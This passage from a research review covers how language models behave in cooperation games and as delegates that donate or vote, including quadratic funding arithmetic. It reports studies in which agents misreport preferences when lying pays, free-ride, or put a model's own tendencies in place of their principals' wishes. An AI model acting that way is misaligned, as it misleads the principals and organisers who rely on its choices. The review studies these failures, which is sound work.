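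The same models then analysed synthetic datasets and wrote scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents handled data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn, and shared one budget for computing costs. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The paper reports regression coefficients rather than a simple correlation between contributions and these grades. Each coefficient estimates how much a grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game score rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same. The controls include instruction-following ability, general knowledge, model size, use of reasoning, task and budget. The main analysis covers 34 models, and a fuller one covers 41 and adds a control for mathematical ability. The table shows the coefficients from both, with the 34-model result first.

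| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: tokens given to the group | −0.04 → −0.05 | +0.32 → +0.15 | 0.00 → −0.27 |
| Weakest link: effort | +0.05 → +0.02 | +0.09 → −0.04 | +0.15 → −0.10 |
| Team production: units withdrawn | −0.01 → −0.02 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.22 → −0.23 |

In the fuller analysis, models that gave more to their group wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness, so contributions don't predict good teamwork in general. In the weakest-link game, where everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort, the 34-model analysis links high effort to better scores on all three grades. Two of those links reverse in the fuller analysis, which undermines one of the paper's main conclusions.

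Only the team-production result is stable, but its meaning is unclear. Kumar and colleagues treat high withdrawals from the shared stock as a failure to conserve resources. Under the game's rules, however, players pay for each unit they withdraw and use it to do their part of the work. If all ten players withdraw the same whole number of units, the project succeeds only if each withdraws at least 6, so a player who withdraws very little is failing to contribute.

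These estimates are also less precise than they appear. The fuller analysis has 3,473 results, but each model's game scores are the same in all of its rows, so the analysis has only 41 models to separate six game scores from several measures of ability. The regression has no term for the remaining differences between models, which probably makes its uncertainty ranges too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe their findings as associations and don't claim that cooperative behaviour causes better reports.

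Some scores may not measure cooperation, because several small models chose numbers near the maximum in different games. They put nearly full effort into the weakest-link game, which counts as cooperative, and took nearly as much as possible from a shared resource, which counts as selfish. In a threshold game where a fair share was about 1 token per round, they gave around 9.

The project also lacks the main conflict of a public goods game. The agents share a budget and a goal, and their prompt gives them no private earnings to protect. The project tests whether they can coordinate and use resources well, which may have little to do with whether an agent would give up its own tokens.

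### Matching the human average

Researchers who use models to simulate people compare the models' choices directly with human ones. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played. All had two players and two options, but the payoffs varied, so cooperation was best in some games and defection in others.

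Across these games, the cooperation rates of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.89 with the human rates, compared with 0.78 for predictions from the Nash equilibrium. Llama cooperated 40% of the time overall and people 48%. Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the equilibrium than to people, so not all the models showed the human-like pattern.

The match also depended on how the researchers obtained Llama's answers. When Llama had to reply with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. It reproduced the human pattern after the researchers revised the instructions, guided it through the payoffs step by step, and used Qwen to filter out replies with logical errors. The 0.89 therefore describes Llama together with this procedure. The researchers also generated predictions for 320 new games and registered a plan to test them with people. This would be a stronger test because nobody could have adjusted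 the procedure to fit the human results.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond average cooperation when comparing LLM agents with people. Its benchmark was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 1,229 people played with their neighbours in one of two networks. The researchers tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation came closest to the human data. Cooperation in the model's groups fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people.

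However, individual model players differed much less from one another than people did. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, neighbours change every round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, neighbours change every round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

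Only the uneven network with fixed neighbours produced a similar spread, perhaps because players there had from 2 to 16 neighbours and so faced very different situations. As in Teo's experiment, varying the temperature didn't remove the gap.

The model also responded to its neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, the probability that an agent who had just cooperated would do so again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. Agents who had just defected, unlike people, cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the rules the agents followed still didn't match those people followed.

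### Recognising a textbook game

A model could match human results because it recognises the experiment and repeats what it has read. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed signs of this while developing their prompts. Words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led the models to bring up familiar game-theory scenarios instead of reasoning about the payoffs given, so the researchers switched to neutral terms and labelled the options A and B.

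They also argue that memory can't explain Llama's choices in the new games, because no human results existed for it to learn. But the model could still have applied a rule it had learned from similar games. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the options "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make recognition less likely. The most direct test would be to compare cooperation in a recognisable game and a disguised version with identical payoffs, but neither paper reports this comparison.

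### Why an average cannot stand in for a person

A good match on averages isn't enough, as the human data behind the 121 games show. The original researchers sorted players into types. About 17% always cooperated, 12% had no clear pattern, and the other 71% followed rules that lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If the players without a pattern cooperate half the time, the overall cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is 17% + 6% = 23%.

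A model that cooperates at random 23% of the time would match this average exactly, but it would agree with a randomly chosen person's decision only about 65% of the time ($0.23^2 + 0.77^2$). A model that always defects would predict individual decisions better, agreeing 77% of the time.

One possible remedy is to give a model information about a particular person, creating what researchers call a digital twin. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked survey respondents to predict how five experimental changes would affect people and their twins. The respondents predicted the effects on people more accurately than the effects on twins. For three of the five changes, the observed effect on the twins fell outside the confidence interval of the respondents' predictions. Intuition about people is therefore an unreliable guide to their twins' behaviour. A twin meant to contribute on someone's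 behalf needs to be compared with that person's own choices, including choices under wordings and returns that weren't used to build the twin.

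## What changes when people delegate contributions to AI

When people delegate a contribution to AI, the amount that reaches the pool depends on several steps. The person, or principal, has a goal, such as giving roughly what the others give, and turns it into an instruction. The agent, or delegate, turns the instruction into a contribution. The other players then react, sometimes to the amount and sometimes just to the possibility that an AI chose it. The principal sees the result and decides whether to delegate again.

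The experiments on groups made up entirely of delegates used simple programs rather than LLMs, and most of the evidence on LLMs as delegates or partners comes from two-player games.

### Agents chosen before the game

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) let people delegate in the collective-risk game. The game again had six players, ten rounds and a target of 120 units, and the risk of loss was 90%.

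Some participants picked one of five agents, labelled only with letters. One always gave 0 units per round, another 2 and another 4. The fourth gave only if the other five players had put in a total of 10 units or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had put in 10 or more. Other participants customised an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold for the others' total, and its response to totals above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change their agent once the game had started.

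| Players | Groups | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents picked from the list | 15 | 87% |
| Six customised agents | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 human groups. With so few groups, this gap could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2). The human groups came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to delegate or play themselves.

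The customised agents show what people wanted their delegates to do. About 31% always gave 2 units, an equal share of the target, and only 8% never gave anything. Another 41% gave more when the others gave less, while 10% gave more when the others gave more. This last pattern, called conditional cooperation, is more common in a standard public goods game. But when the group must reach a threshold, making up for a missing payment can save everyone's money, including the principal's.

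Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helps because it commits people to a plan. A person who sees a partner give nothing may get angry and stop giving, while an agent keeps following its rule. But the commitment may not require a machine. They mention an earlier experiment by de Melo and co-authors in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent, and the result was the same when people stated in advance what they would do in every situation, as in the strategy method. If the benefit comes from planning ahead, an LLM that chooses a new amount each round may not provide it.

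Delegation also made earnings more unequal, since some agents contributed much more than others in the same group. Most participants said they would rather make their own decisions next time, although those who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the unequal earnings may explain this reluctance. People may also want to stay in control.

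### Small errors that nobody could correct

A larger experiment by much the same team found no increase in success when people delegated. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 460 people play in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss. The agents were again simple programs that responded to the others' average contribution in the previous round and could switch to a second set of rules once the pool reached an amount the principal chose. In some groups, players could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and in others any whole number from 0 to 4.

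| Options per round | Total contributions | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 or 4 | Higher with delegation | No significant difference |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | No significant difference | About 50% with delegation, 91% without |

With three options, delegation therefore raised contributions but not success. With five, it left contributions about the same and sharply reduced success.

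Totals varied much more among delegating groups than among human groups. With three options, delegating groups collected 92 units on average in the first game, well above the target of 80. But an average near or above the target doesn't help groups that fall short. People who played for themselves could watch the pool and adjust in the last few rounds, while delegators couldn't step in when their agents were going to miss the target.

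For example, suppose all four agents give 2 units in the first round. After that, each gives 4 if the others gave less than 2 on average in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. So they all give 0 in the second round, 4 in the third, 0 in the fourth, and so on. After nine rounds, the pool holds 72 units, and 2 more from each agent would save everyone's money. But all four have just given 4, so they all give nothing and the group fails, even though the rule they share looks sensible.

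Near misses are also expensive. In the example, each player has paid 18 units and has a one-half chance of keeping the other 22, which is worth 11 on average. Reaching the target in equal shares would have left each player with 20, and giving nothing would also have left each with 20 on average.

Terrucha and colleagues then surprised the groups with a second game and let delegators reprogram their agents. Delegators whose groups had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. With three options, the average total moved to 79.9 units, almost exactly the target, but many groups still missed it. Among people playing for themselves, groups that had failed the first game tended to give less in the second than groups that had succeeded. But only seven of these human groups had failed, so the contrast with delegators is weak evidence that delegation makes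 people more persistent.

The researchers point out that the two experiments differed in group size, risk and options, and any of these differences might explain why delegation seemed to help in only one of them. The small number of groups in the first experiment might also explain it.

An LLM could avoid the error in the example because it can read the total and see that one round is left, but it won't necessarily do so. In the same kind of game, Qwen3-235B often withheld the last payment when its group was just short of the target.

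### More generous, but less cooperative

Terrucha and Köbis have since compared several kinds of delegate, including LLMs. Terrucha's research centre, RC Trust (2026), reported the first results from a programme designed for 3,200 people. Participants decided for themselves, had to delegate, or could choose whether to delegate. Depending on the agent, those who delegated wrote its rules, set its goal, selected its training data or, for an LLM, wrote its prompt.

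In the first results, delegation made people more generous in the dictator game but less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. It also reduced cooperation in two other games:

- **Stag hunt.** Cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates, but is risky if they might not.
- **Snowdrift game.** A player does best to let the other do the work, but it is better to do the work alone than to leave it undone.

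No simple account fits all four results. If delegation made people more selfish, they should have given less in the dictator game. If it made them more pessimistic about their partners, they would cooperate less in the stag hunt, but self-interested players would cooperate more in the snowdrift game, where the best response to a partner who does nothing is to do the work. The announcement gives no figures. It also doesn't separate LLMs from the other agents, so the effect might come mainly from one type of delegate.

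The results still suggest caution about using the dictator game to predict contributions. A principal may instruct an agent to be generous when nobody else has a choice to make, but to give less when the outcome also depends on others' choices.

People were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing the game themselves. In a public goods game, this could favour selfish agents, because a free-rider earns more than the contributors in its group. Someone who looks only at earnings might keep using a selfish agent without having asked for one. This is the same pressure as in the simulations where users copy high earners, although Terrucha and Köbis observed people choosing between delegating and playing, not between agents.

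### Whether a model follows the instruction

An instruction can fail even if the person giving it knows exactly what they want. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 turns a described personality into choices. Phelps and Russell wrote three prompts for each of four attitudes. For example, one altruistic prompt described a "selfless philanthropist", and one competitive prompt described a "ruthless equities trader". Control prompts suggested no particular attitude.

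The model played a dictator game with $4 to divide and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners:

| Instruction | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The instructions moved both measures in the expected direction. The altruistic prompts raised giving even though the game's instructions told every player to earn money for itself. But the model mostly gave either nothing or half, so an instruction to be generous seems to have meant an equal split at most. A person who wants the model to give 80% would probably have to state the amount.

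The 41% cooperation rate under the selfish prompts is compatible with obeying them, because some cooperation is profitable in a repeated game. Two of the four scripted partners copied the model's previous move, one always cooperated, and one always defected. A selfish player that knew its partner's rule and the length of the game would cooperate in five of six rounds with each copying partner and never with the other two, which comes to 42% overall.

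GPT-3.5 reached almost the same average, but it responded to its partners in the wrong way. Two of its three versions cooperated more with a partner who always cooperated than with one who always defected, although the right choice against both is to defect every time. They also treated a partner that defected first and then copied their moves much like one that always defected, and so missed the chance to win its cooperation. A principal who checked only the average would conclude that the agent was following the instruction well.

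The three versions, all released in 2023, also responded differently to the same instructions. Under the altruistic prompts, the newest version cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever its partner did, while the two older ones gave less to uncooperative partners. Depending on the instruction, between 4% and 15% of the prisoner's dilemma games produced no usable result because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. Anyone who deploys a delegate would need to decide in advance what happens to the principal's money in such cases.

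GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer ones often follow selfish instructions closely, as in the CoopEval games. However, Grok 4.20 kept contributing in the collective-risk game even when told to care only about its own payoff.

The form of the instruction can also change what people ask for. The review by Han and colleagues describes experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated, especially when the agent's design let them get a dishonest result without openly asking for it. Similarly, a person who is uncomfortable writing "give nothing" might readily write "get me the best return", which leads to the same choice in a one-shot public goods game.

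### Giving less when others may use AI

AI can also change how much people contribute when they decide for themselves. In April 2026, Atella-Suri and Kube tested this by randomly assigning 241 people from the University of Bonn's subject pool to three conditions. Participants played the usual 20-token, four-player game once.

In one condition, nobody in the group could use AI. In another, participants could not use it themselves but knew that some of the others might. In the third, participants could use AI and knew that some of the others might too. The table shows average answers in tokens.

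| | Nobody may use AI | Only others may use AI | Participant and others may use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 | 7.06 |
| Expected contribution by others | 7.79 | 7.28 | 6.39 |
| Contribution the participant considers appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 | 6.06 |
| Contribution others are thought to consider appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | 6.54 |

People who could not use AI gave about two tokens (22%) less when others might use it. The paper reports a drop of about 29% because it divides the drop by the lower average instead of the higher one. The reported p-value is 0.042, but a rough t-test from the published averages and standard deviations gives 0.07. The evidence for a drop is therefore only moderate, and its true size could be much smaller or larger than two tokens.

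The unequal rule itself could have annoyed participants who were not allowed to use AI, but those who were allowed gave just as little, so resentment at the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Atella-Suri and Kube varied permission to use AI rather than actual use, so participants in the third condition may also have followed AI advice to give less.

Lower expectations explain little of the drop. People who thought others might use AI expected others to contribute only half a token less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contribution they thought others would consider appropriate changed most clearly, falling by two tokens. They also felt less close to their group, rating their closeness at 5 instead of 6.2 on an 11-point scale.

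The researchers' regressions give little support to their suggestion that changed beliefs may partly explain the lower contributions. When they controlled for all three beliefs, people whose partners might use AI still gave 2.2 to 2.5 tokens less, a gap at least as large as before. Controlling for closeness as well did not remove the gap. These results don't rule out beliefs as a cause, because participants reported their beliefs after contributing and may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices.

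The strategy method showed that most people still responded to what others gave. The share of conditional cooperators was 73% when nobody could use AI and 80% when only others might use it, and the share of free-riders barely changed. But conditional cooperators matched others less closely when those others might use AI, adding about 0.80 tokens instead of 0.94 for each extra token the others gave.

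The same people then played a weakest-link game, where each player puts up to 20 hours into a project and everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. With AI, average effort fell by 18%, from 12.6 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, because a good adviser should recognise that everyone earns the most if all four put in 20 hours. People apparently did not trust AI-assisted partners to coordinate on that outcome.

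### Different chatbots, opposite advice

Atella-Suri and Kube posed as participants and entered the decision problems into two chatbots, 100 times each, to see what AI would have advised. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast advised giving nothing in 43 runs and giving all 20 tokens in 54.

If people followed this advice exactly, ChatGPT users would give at most 1 token on average and Gemini users at least 10.8. People who played without AI gave 9.5, so AI advice could almost eliminate contributions or raise them slightly, depending on which chatbot people used. In 86% of strategy-method runs, ChatGPT recommended free-riding no matter how much the others gave. Gemini did so in 43% of runs and recommended matching the others' average in another 54%.

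The models' advice also differed in the weakest-link game, where a selfish player has no reason to contribute less than the others. ChatGPT advised putting in no hours in 81 of 100 runs, while Gemini advised putting in all 20 hours in 95. A player who puts in 20 hours on Gemini's advice earns nothing if even one partner puts in none on ChatGPT's advice, while that partner keeps 20 coins. Advice that works well when everyone follows it can hurt the person who receives it if others use a different assistant.

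Participants were thus right to be uncertain about AI-assisted partners, but whether they were right to expect lower contributions depends on which chatbot the partners used and whether they took its advice. The simulation shows only what two fast models recommended when given these descriptions of the games. A user who mentioned a charitable goal, or asked what would be best for the group, might get very different advice.

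### When people know the partner is an AI

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 3,552 people in two-player games. When participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, they behaved less fairly and showed less trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination.

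When participants were unsure whether they faced a person or an LLM, there was no such drop. This seems to conflict with the Bonn results, where uncertainty alone lowered contributions. The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues was far larger, so its result is more precise, but the two experiments also tested different things. In Bonn, people still made every final decision, and the rules emphasized that some players might have AI help and others might not. Groups of four may also react differently from pairs.

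Participants often handed their decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other person would not find out. They also had trouble distinguishing its decisions from human ones. Telling people about AI delegates may therefore make them cooperate less, while hiding the delegates encourages more people to use them. If people later learn that hidden delegates are common, they may suspect everyone.

People may also blame AI partners for failures they didn't cause. In the mixed groups run by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 12 of the 15 people in groups that missed the target thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, about half the people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed about 8% more. These participants had trouble telling which players were agents, so they may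 have relied on a general belief that machines are selfish.

A fair delegate can reduce the machine penalty more than one that is as generous as possible. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people chat with a partner before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each partner was either a person or an LLM instructed to help the other player, to care only about its own earnings, or to be fair while putting its own interests slightly first.

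When participants knew they were facing a machine, they cooperated with the fair LLM about as much as with a human partner. They cooperated less with both the selfish LLM, which usually defected, and the helpful LLM, which almost always cooperated. They rated the helpful LLM as more trustworthy than a human partner but less intelligent. Some apparently saw its reliable cooperation as an opportunity to exploit it.

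All three kinds of LLM promised to cooperate in nearly every chat, so the promises can't explain the difference. The fair LLM sometimes broke its promises, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation, but only a correlation, between occasional broken promises and more human cooperation. In a one-shot game, people choose before they learn whether a partner kept its promise, so a broken promise can influence only later games. How the fair LLM negotiated may have mattered more. People who had played with it expected more cooperation from other participants than people in any other condition did.

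Telling an agent to be generous whatever happens may lead others to contribute less, while telling it to be fair may encourage them to do their part. This lesson is harder to apply in a public goods game, where withholding a contribution hurts the whole group.

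## AI delegates that donate and vote in funding rounds

In a public goods game, a delegate only decides how much to give, but in a funding round it also has to choose between projects. The right choice depends on what its principal cares about. Most of the evidence on how models choose comes from votes, particularly in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money.

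### Language models as voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared 180 university students in Zurich with equally large groups of GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 voters. Both models date from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. The voters chose among 24 city projects for a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs, with one project for each combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. In the main version, each voter picked exactly five projects.

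Some model voters got a persona, a short description based on one student's survey answers about their home district, their favourite category and how much cost mattered to them. The others all got the same prompt.

| Voters | Agreement with the students' overall ranking | Overlap with one student's picks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
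| GPT-4 with personas | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The first measure is 1 if two groups rank the projects identically, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The second divides the number of projects on both lists by the number on at least one, and two random lists of five would score about 0.13. Even when given a persona, a GPT-4 voter typically shared only a little over two of its five picks with the student it represented, compared with one for random picks.

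The models' choices were also less diverse than the students'. Without personas, two GPT-4 voters at the standard temperature typically shared three or four of their five projects. A higher temperature spread their votes about as widely as the students', but the extra variety was mostly random. Unlike the students, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially bicycle projects, and LLaMA-2 favoured projects for children.

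Personas weakened GPT-4's preference for transport but made it more self-interested than the students. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and the agents with their personas gave an even larger share. The agents were prompted to choose based on personal interest, and their personas contained little besides a district and a favourite category, so they had no information that would lead them to support other districts.

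Reversing the list of projects also reshuffled LLaMA-2's overall ranking, and reversing the projects' ID numbers moved GPT-4's least popular projects up. Each agent still gave a convincing reason for its vote, so a principal who read only their own agent's explanation would not have noticed a problem.

### Predicting what a person wants

A delegate is most useful when its principal has not looked at the projects, but then it has to infer the principal's preferences. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested models on 24 budgeting votes by online workers. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters. The models had to pick the set of projects that would satisfy the voters most within the budget. Their input was either the votes as numbers, the votes rewritten as ordinary sentences, or only each voter's age, sex and education.

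Models that were not given the votes performed competitively and sometimes did better than models given the numerical votes. This supports delegation less than it seems to, because a model can predict that cheap, broadly useful projects will be popular without information about any one voter's preferences. Each model also planned for the whole community, so mistakes about individuals could cancel out.

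*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes a project by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues that trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individual citizens' political preferences. According to Yang and colleagues, the project suggests that model-augmented data can estimate the preferences of all participants better than a sample of people can. A better estimate for the group could still be wrong about many of its members.

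*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a similar result from *DAO-AI* (2025), in which Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals in eight decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are online communities whose members vote on rules and spending with digital tokens. The agents' decisions closely matched the actual outcomes. If most of those proposals passed, though, an agent that always voted yes would also have matched most outcomes.

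Jarrett and colleagues propose that a good delegate should lead the group to the outcome it would have reached if the person represented had taken part. This standard has the same weakness, because almost any agent meets it in a lopsided vote, where one vote doesn't change the result. Quadratic funding is a stricter test, since every donation changes the amount a project receives.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied delegates on a public platform with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user, stores a profile, and then writes opinions and ranks proposals while the user is away. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from the stored profile alone and 0.649 for those they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from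 stored profiles opened with the same phrase.

Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote equally similar opinions (0.747), so varying the models may not restore the lost variety. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from stored profiles, and similar wording does not always mean similar votes. Still, the results suggest that asking people about the specific projects in a round would help more than collecting general personal facts.

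### Reporting preferences honestly

Even a delegate that knows its principal's preferences might not report them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Matching" here means assigning people to partners or places without prices, such as students to schools, and is unrelated to matching funds.

Five agents each received a true ranking of five places and submitted a ranking that could differ from it. A fixed rule then assigned the places. Under deferred acceptance, each agent applies to the first place on its submitted list. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. No agent can gain by lying, because an early acceptance never blocks a later applicant the place ranks higher.

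| Rule | Can lying help an applicant? | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. The first two rows use comparable instructions, but the comparison in the last row is looser.

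The agents behaved differently under the Boston rule, which makes every acceptance final. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already full, so listing a safer place first can help. Many agents did this and often got a better place as a result. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying about their preferences often left them worse off.

The agents therefore reported preferences honestly mainly when doing so served the applicant's interest. A principal may be happy with a delegate that lies profitably, but such lies are a problem for an organiser who needs to know what people value. Participants can also act strategically in quadratic funding with a limited pool, as project teams on Gitcoin did by donating to each other.

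The agents may have been honest partly because they had learned about the assignment rule from textbooks. They sometimes named the rule and its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that institutions publish explanations of their rules so that future models can learn them. Agents were about four percentage points less truthful when the same problem was described as a job market instead of a school or nursery allocation.

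### Twenty-five donors and two projects

The following example is arithmetic, not an experimental finding. Suppose 20 people value project A, five value project B, and each has $1 to give. If everyone supports their preferred project, quadratic funding, which squares the sum of the gifts' square roots, awards A $400 and B $25. If 25 delegates instead split each dollar evenly, each project is awarded

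$$\left(25\sqrt{0.5}\right)^2 = 312.5$$

dollars, and the awards no longer show which project people value more. A smaller shift already does much of the damage:

| Share of each dollar given to the preferred project | Award to A | Award to B | Match the sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400.00 | $25.00 | $400 |
| 90% | $422.50 | $122.50 | $520 |
| 60% | $347.98 | $272.98 | $596 |
| 50% | $312.50 | $312.50 | $600 |

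When delegates move ten cents of each dollar, A's advantage falls from 16:1 to about 3.4:1, because the square root makes a ten-cent gift count almost a third as much as a one-dollar gift. With an ordinary one-to-one match, the same shift would reduce A's advantage only from 4:1 to about 2.8:1.

The even split also costs the sponsor 50% more. Pasquini proves that the required match is largest when all donors divide their money between projects in the same proportions. For 25 people with $1 each, the even split requires the maximum match of $600.

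With a fixed pool, the loss falls on project A instead of the sponsor. Suppose the sponsor has $200 and scales all the matches down to fit. If everyone supports their preferred project, A gets $210 and B gets $15, including direct gifts. If delegates split evenly between the projects, each project gets $112.50, so A loses $97.50 to B.

People don't always express strong preferences either. Pasquini found that Gitcoin donors tended to spread small donations across many projects. Some may have wanted to support all those projects, in which case a delegate that splits the money would serve them well.

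### Free-riding delegates

Delegates might also keep the money instead of donating it. Models told to maximise their own points nearly always free-rode in the CoopEval games, and ChatGPT 5.3 Instant usually advised giving nothing in the Bonn experiment's public goods game. In the two-project example, if half of A's delegates kept their dollar, A's award would fall from $400 to $100.

But quadratic funding can make giving worthwhile even for a selfish principal. If one of A's 20 supporters keeps the dollar, A's award falls by $39, from $400 to $361. A supporter who gets five cents of benefit from each extra dollar for A would therefore get $1.95 of benefit from giving that dollar. With the fixed pool of $200, the same gift brings A only about $2.05, which is worth about ten cents to the supporter. A delegate that correctly calculates a selfish principal's return would give under the full formula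 and keep the money when the pool is this small.

This problem doesn't arise when delegates vote on how to spend money that already belongs to a community. Voting costs the principal nothing, so a selfish delegate has no reason to abstain. It may still vote for projects that benefit its principal at everyone else's expense.

### Delegates with fixed defaults

A sponsor who enlarges the matching pool usually hopes to attract more donations, but will get no extra ones if delegates give the same amount regardless of the match. The collective-risk games support this concern, because most of the models gave about as much when the risk of loss was low as when it was high. Those models did not choose between projects, so we can only guess whether delegates would also split their gifts evenly.

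Platforms can also set defaults. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose a pre-filled amount, and the Zurich votes changed with the order of the list. A suggested donation or a prominent position could influence thousands of delegates at once. Platforms could randomise the order of projects for each delegate, which would at least stop the same projects from benefiting every time.

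Fixed giving has one advantage. A delegate that always gives its dollar to the project its principal named will keep giving when other donors drop out, and it will not be drawn into reciprocal deals.

### Many delegates on one model

Quadratic funding rewards broad support, and it counts 25 delegates running on one model as 25 separate supporters. If the delegates follow the model's own preference for project A instead of their principals' wishes, A is awarded $625 and B nothing. If the model favors B, the minority's project, B gets everything. GPT-4's preference for transport in Zurich and the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that a model's own tendencies can replace its principals' preferences.

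Shared mistakes are more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose each of the 25 delegates has a 10% chance of supporting the wrong project. If the mistakes are independent, A receives about $345 on average and B about $45. If the delegates always err together, the awards are correct in nine rounds out of ten, but in the tenth, A receives $25 and B receives $400.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) argues that competition between providers reduces the risk of manipulation because people can switch models. Switching would help against a company that deliberately favoured certain projects, but less so if models from different companies have similar tendencies, as the externally hosted agents on Habermolt may have.

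### What delegates could improve

Many people never take part in funding rounds, so comparing delegates with a round in which everyone donates makes them look worse than they should. If only five of A's 20 supporters donate while all five of B's do, each project is awarded $25. Faithful delegates for the other 15 would restore A's award to $400. Delegates need little intelligence for this if their principals have named a project. In Zurich, GPT-4 already followed the rule for dividing ten points between projects, but LLaMA-2 often broke it.

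*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) tested delegates that vote for absent members in groups that vote repeatedly. Some voting rules compensate people who lost earlier votes, but these rules work less well when people miss rounds. The delegates learned absent members' preferences from their past votes. They made the outcomes more proportional and rarely changed which option won. Because they need a voting history to learn from, they would help new members less.

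Delegates can also examine more options than the people they represent. Parties and candidates bundle many proposals together partly because few people have time to judge each one, and *Augmented Democracy* argues that software agents could make it manageable to decide on each proposal separately. Few people have time to judge every project in a funding round with hundreds of small projects, either.

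Delegates could make quadratic funding work more as it does in theory. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* explains that the efficient outcome of quadratic funding is an equilibrium in which selfish donors repeatedly adjust their gifts in response to one another's. Software can keep checking a funding round to make these adjustments, which few people would do. With a limited matching pool, however, this equilibrium is no longer efficient, and faster adjustment may only intensify the competition between projects.

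Lazar and Manuali object even to AI representatives that predict people's preferences accurately. They argue that taking part in democratic decisions is valuable partly for its own sake, and that people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure to settle their differences. This objection applies more strongly to votes on public money than to private donations, where people already delegate decisions to charities and foundations.

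### AI agents voting on community treasuries

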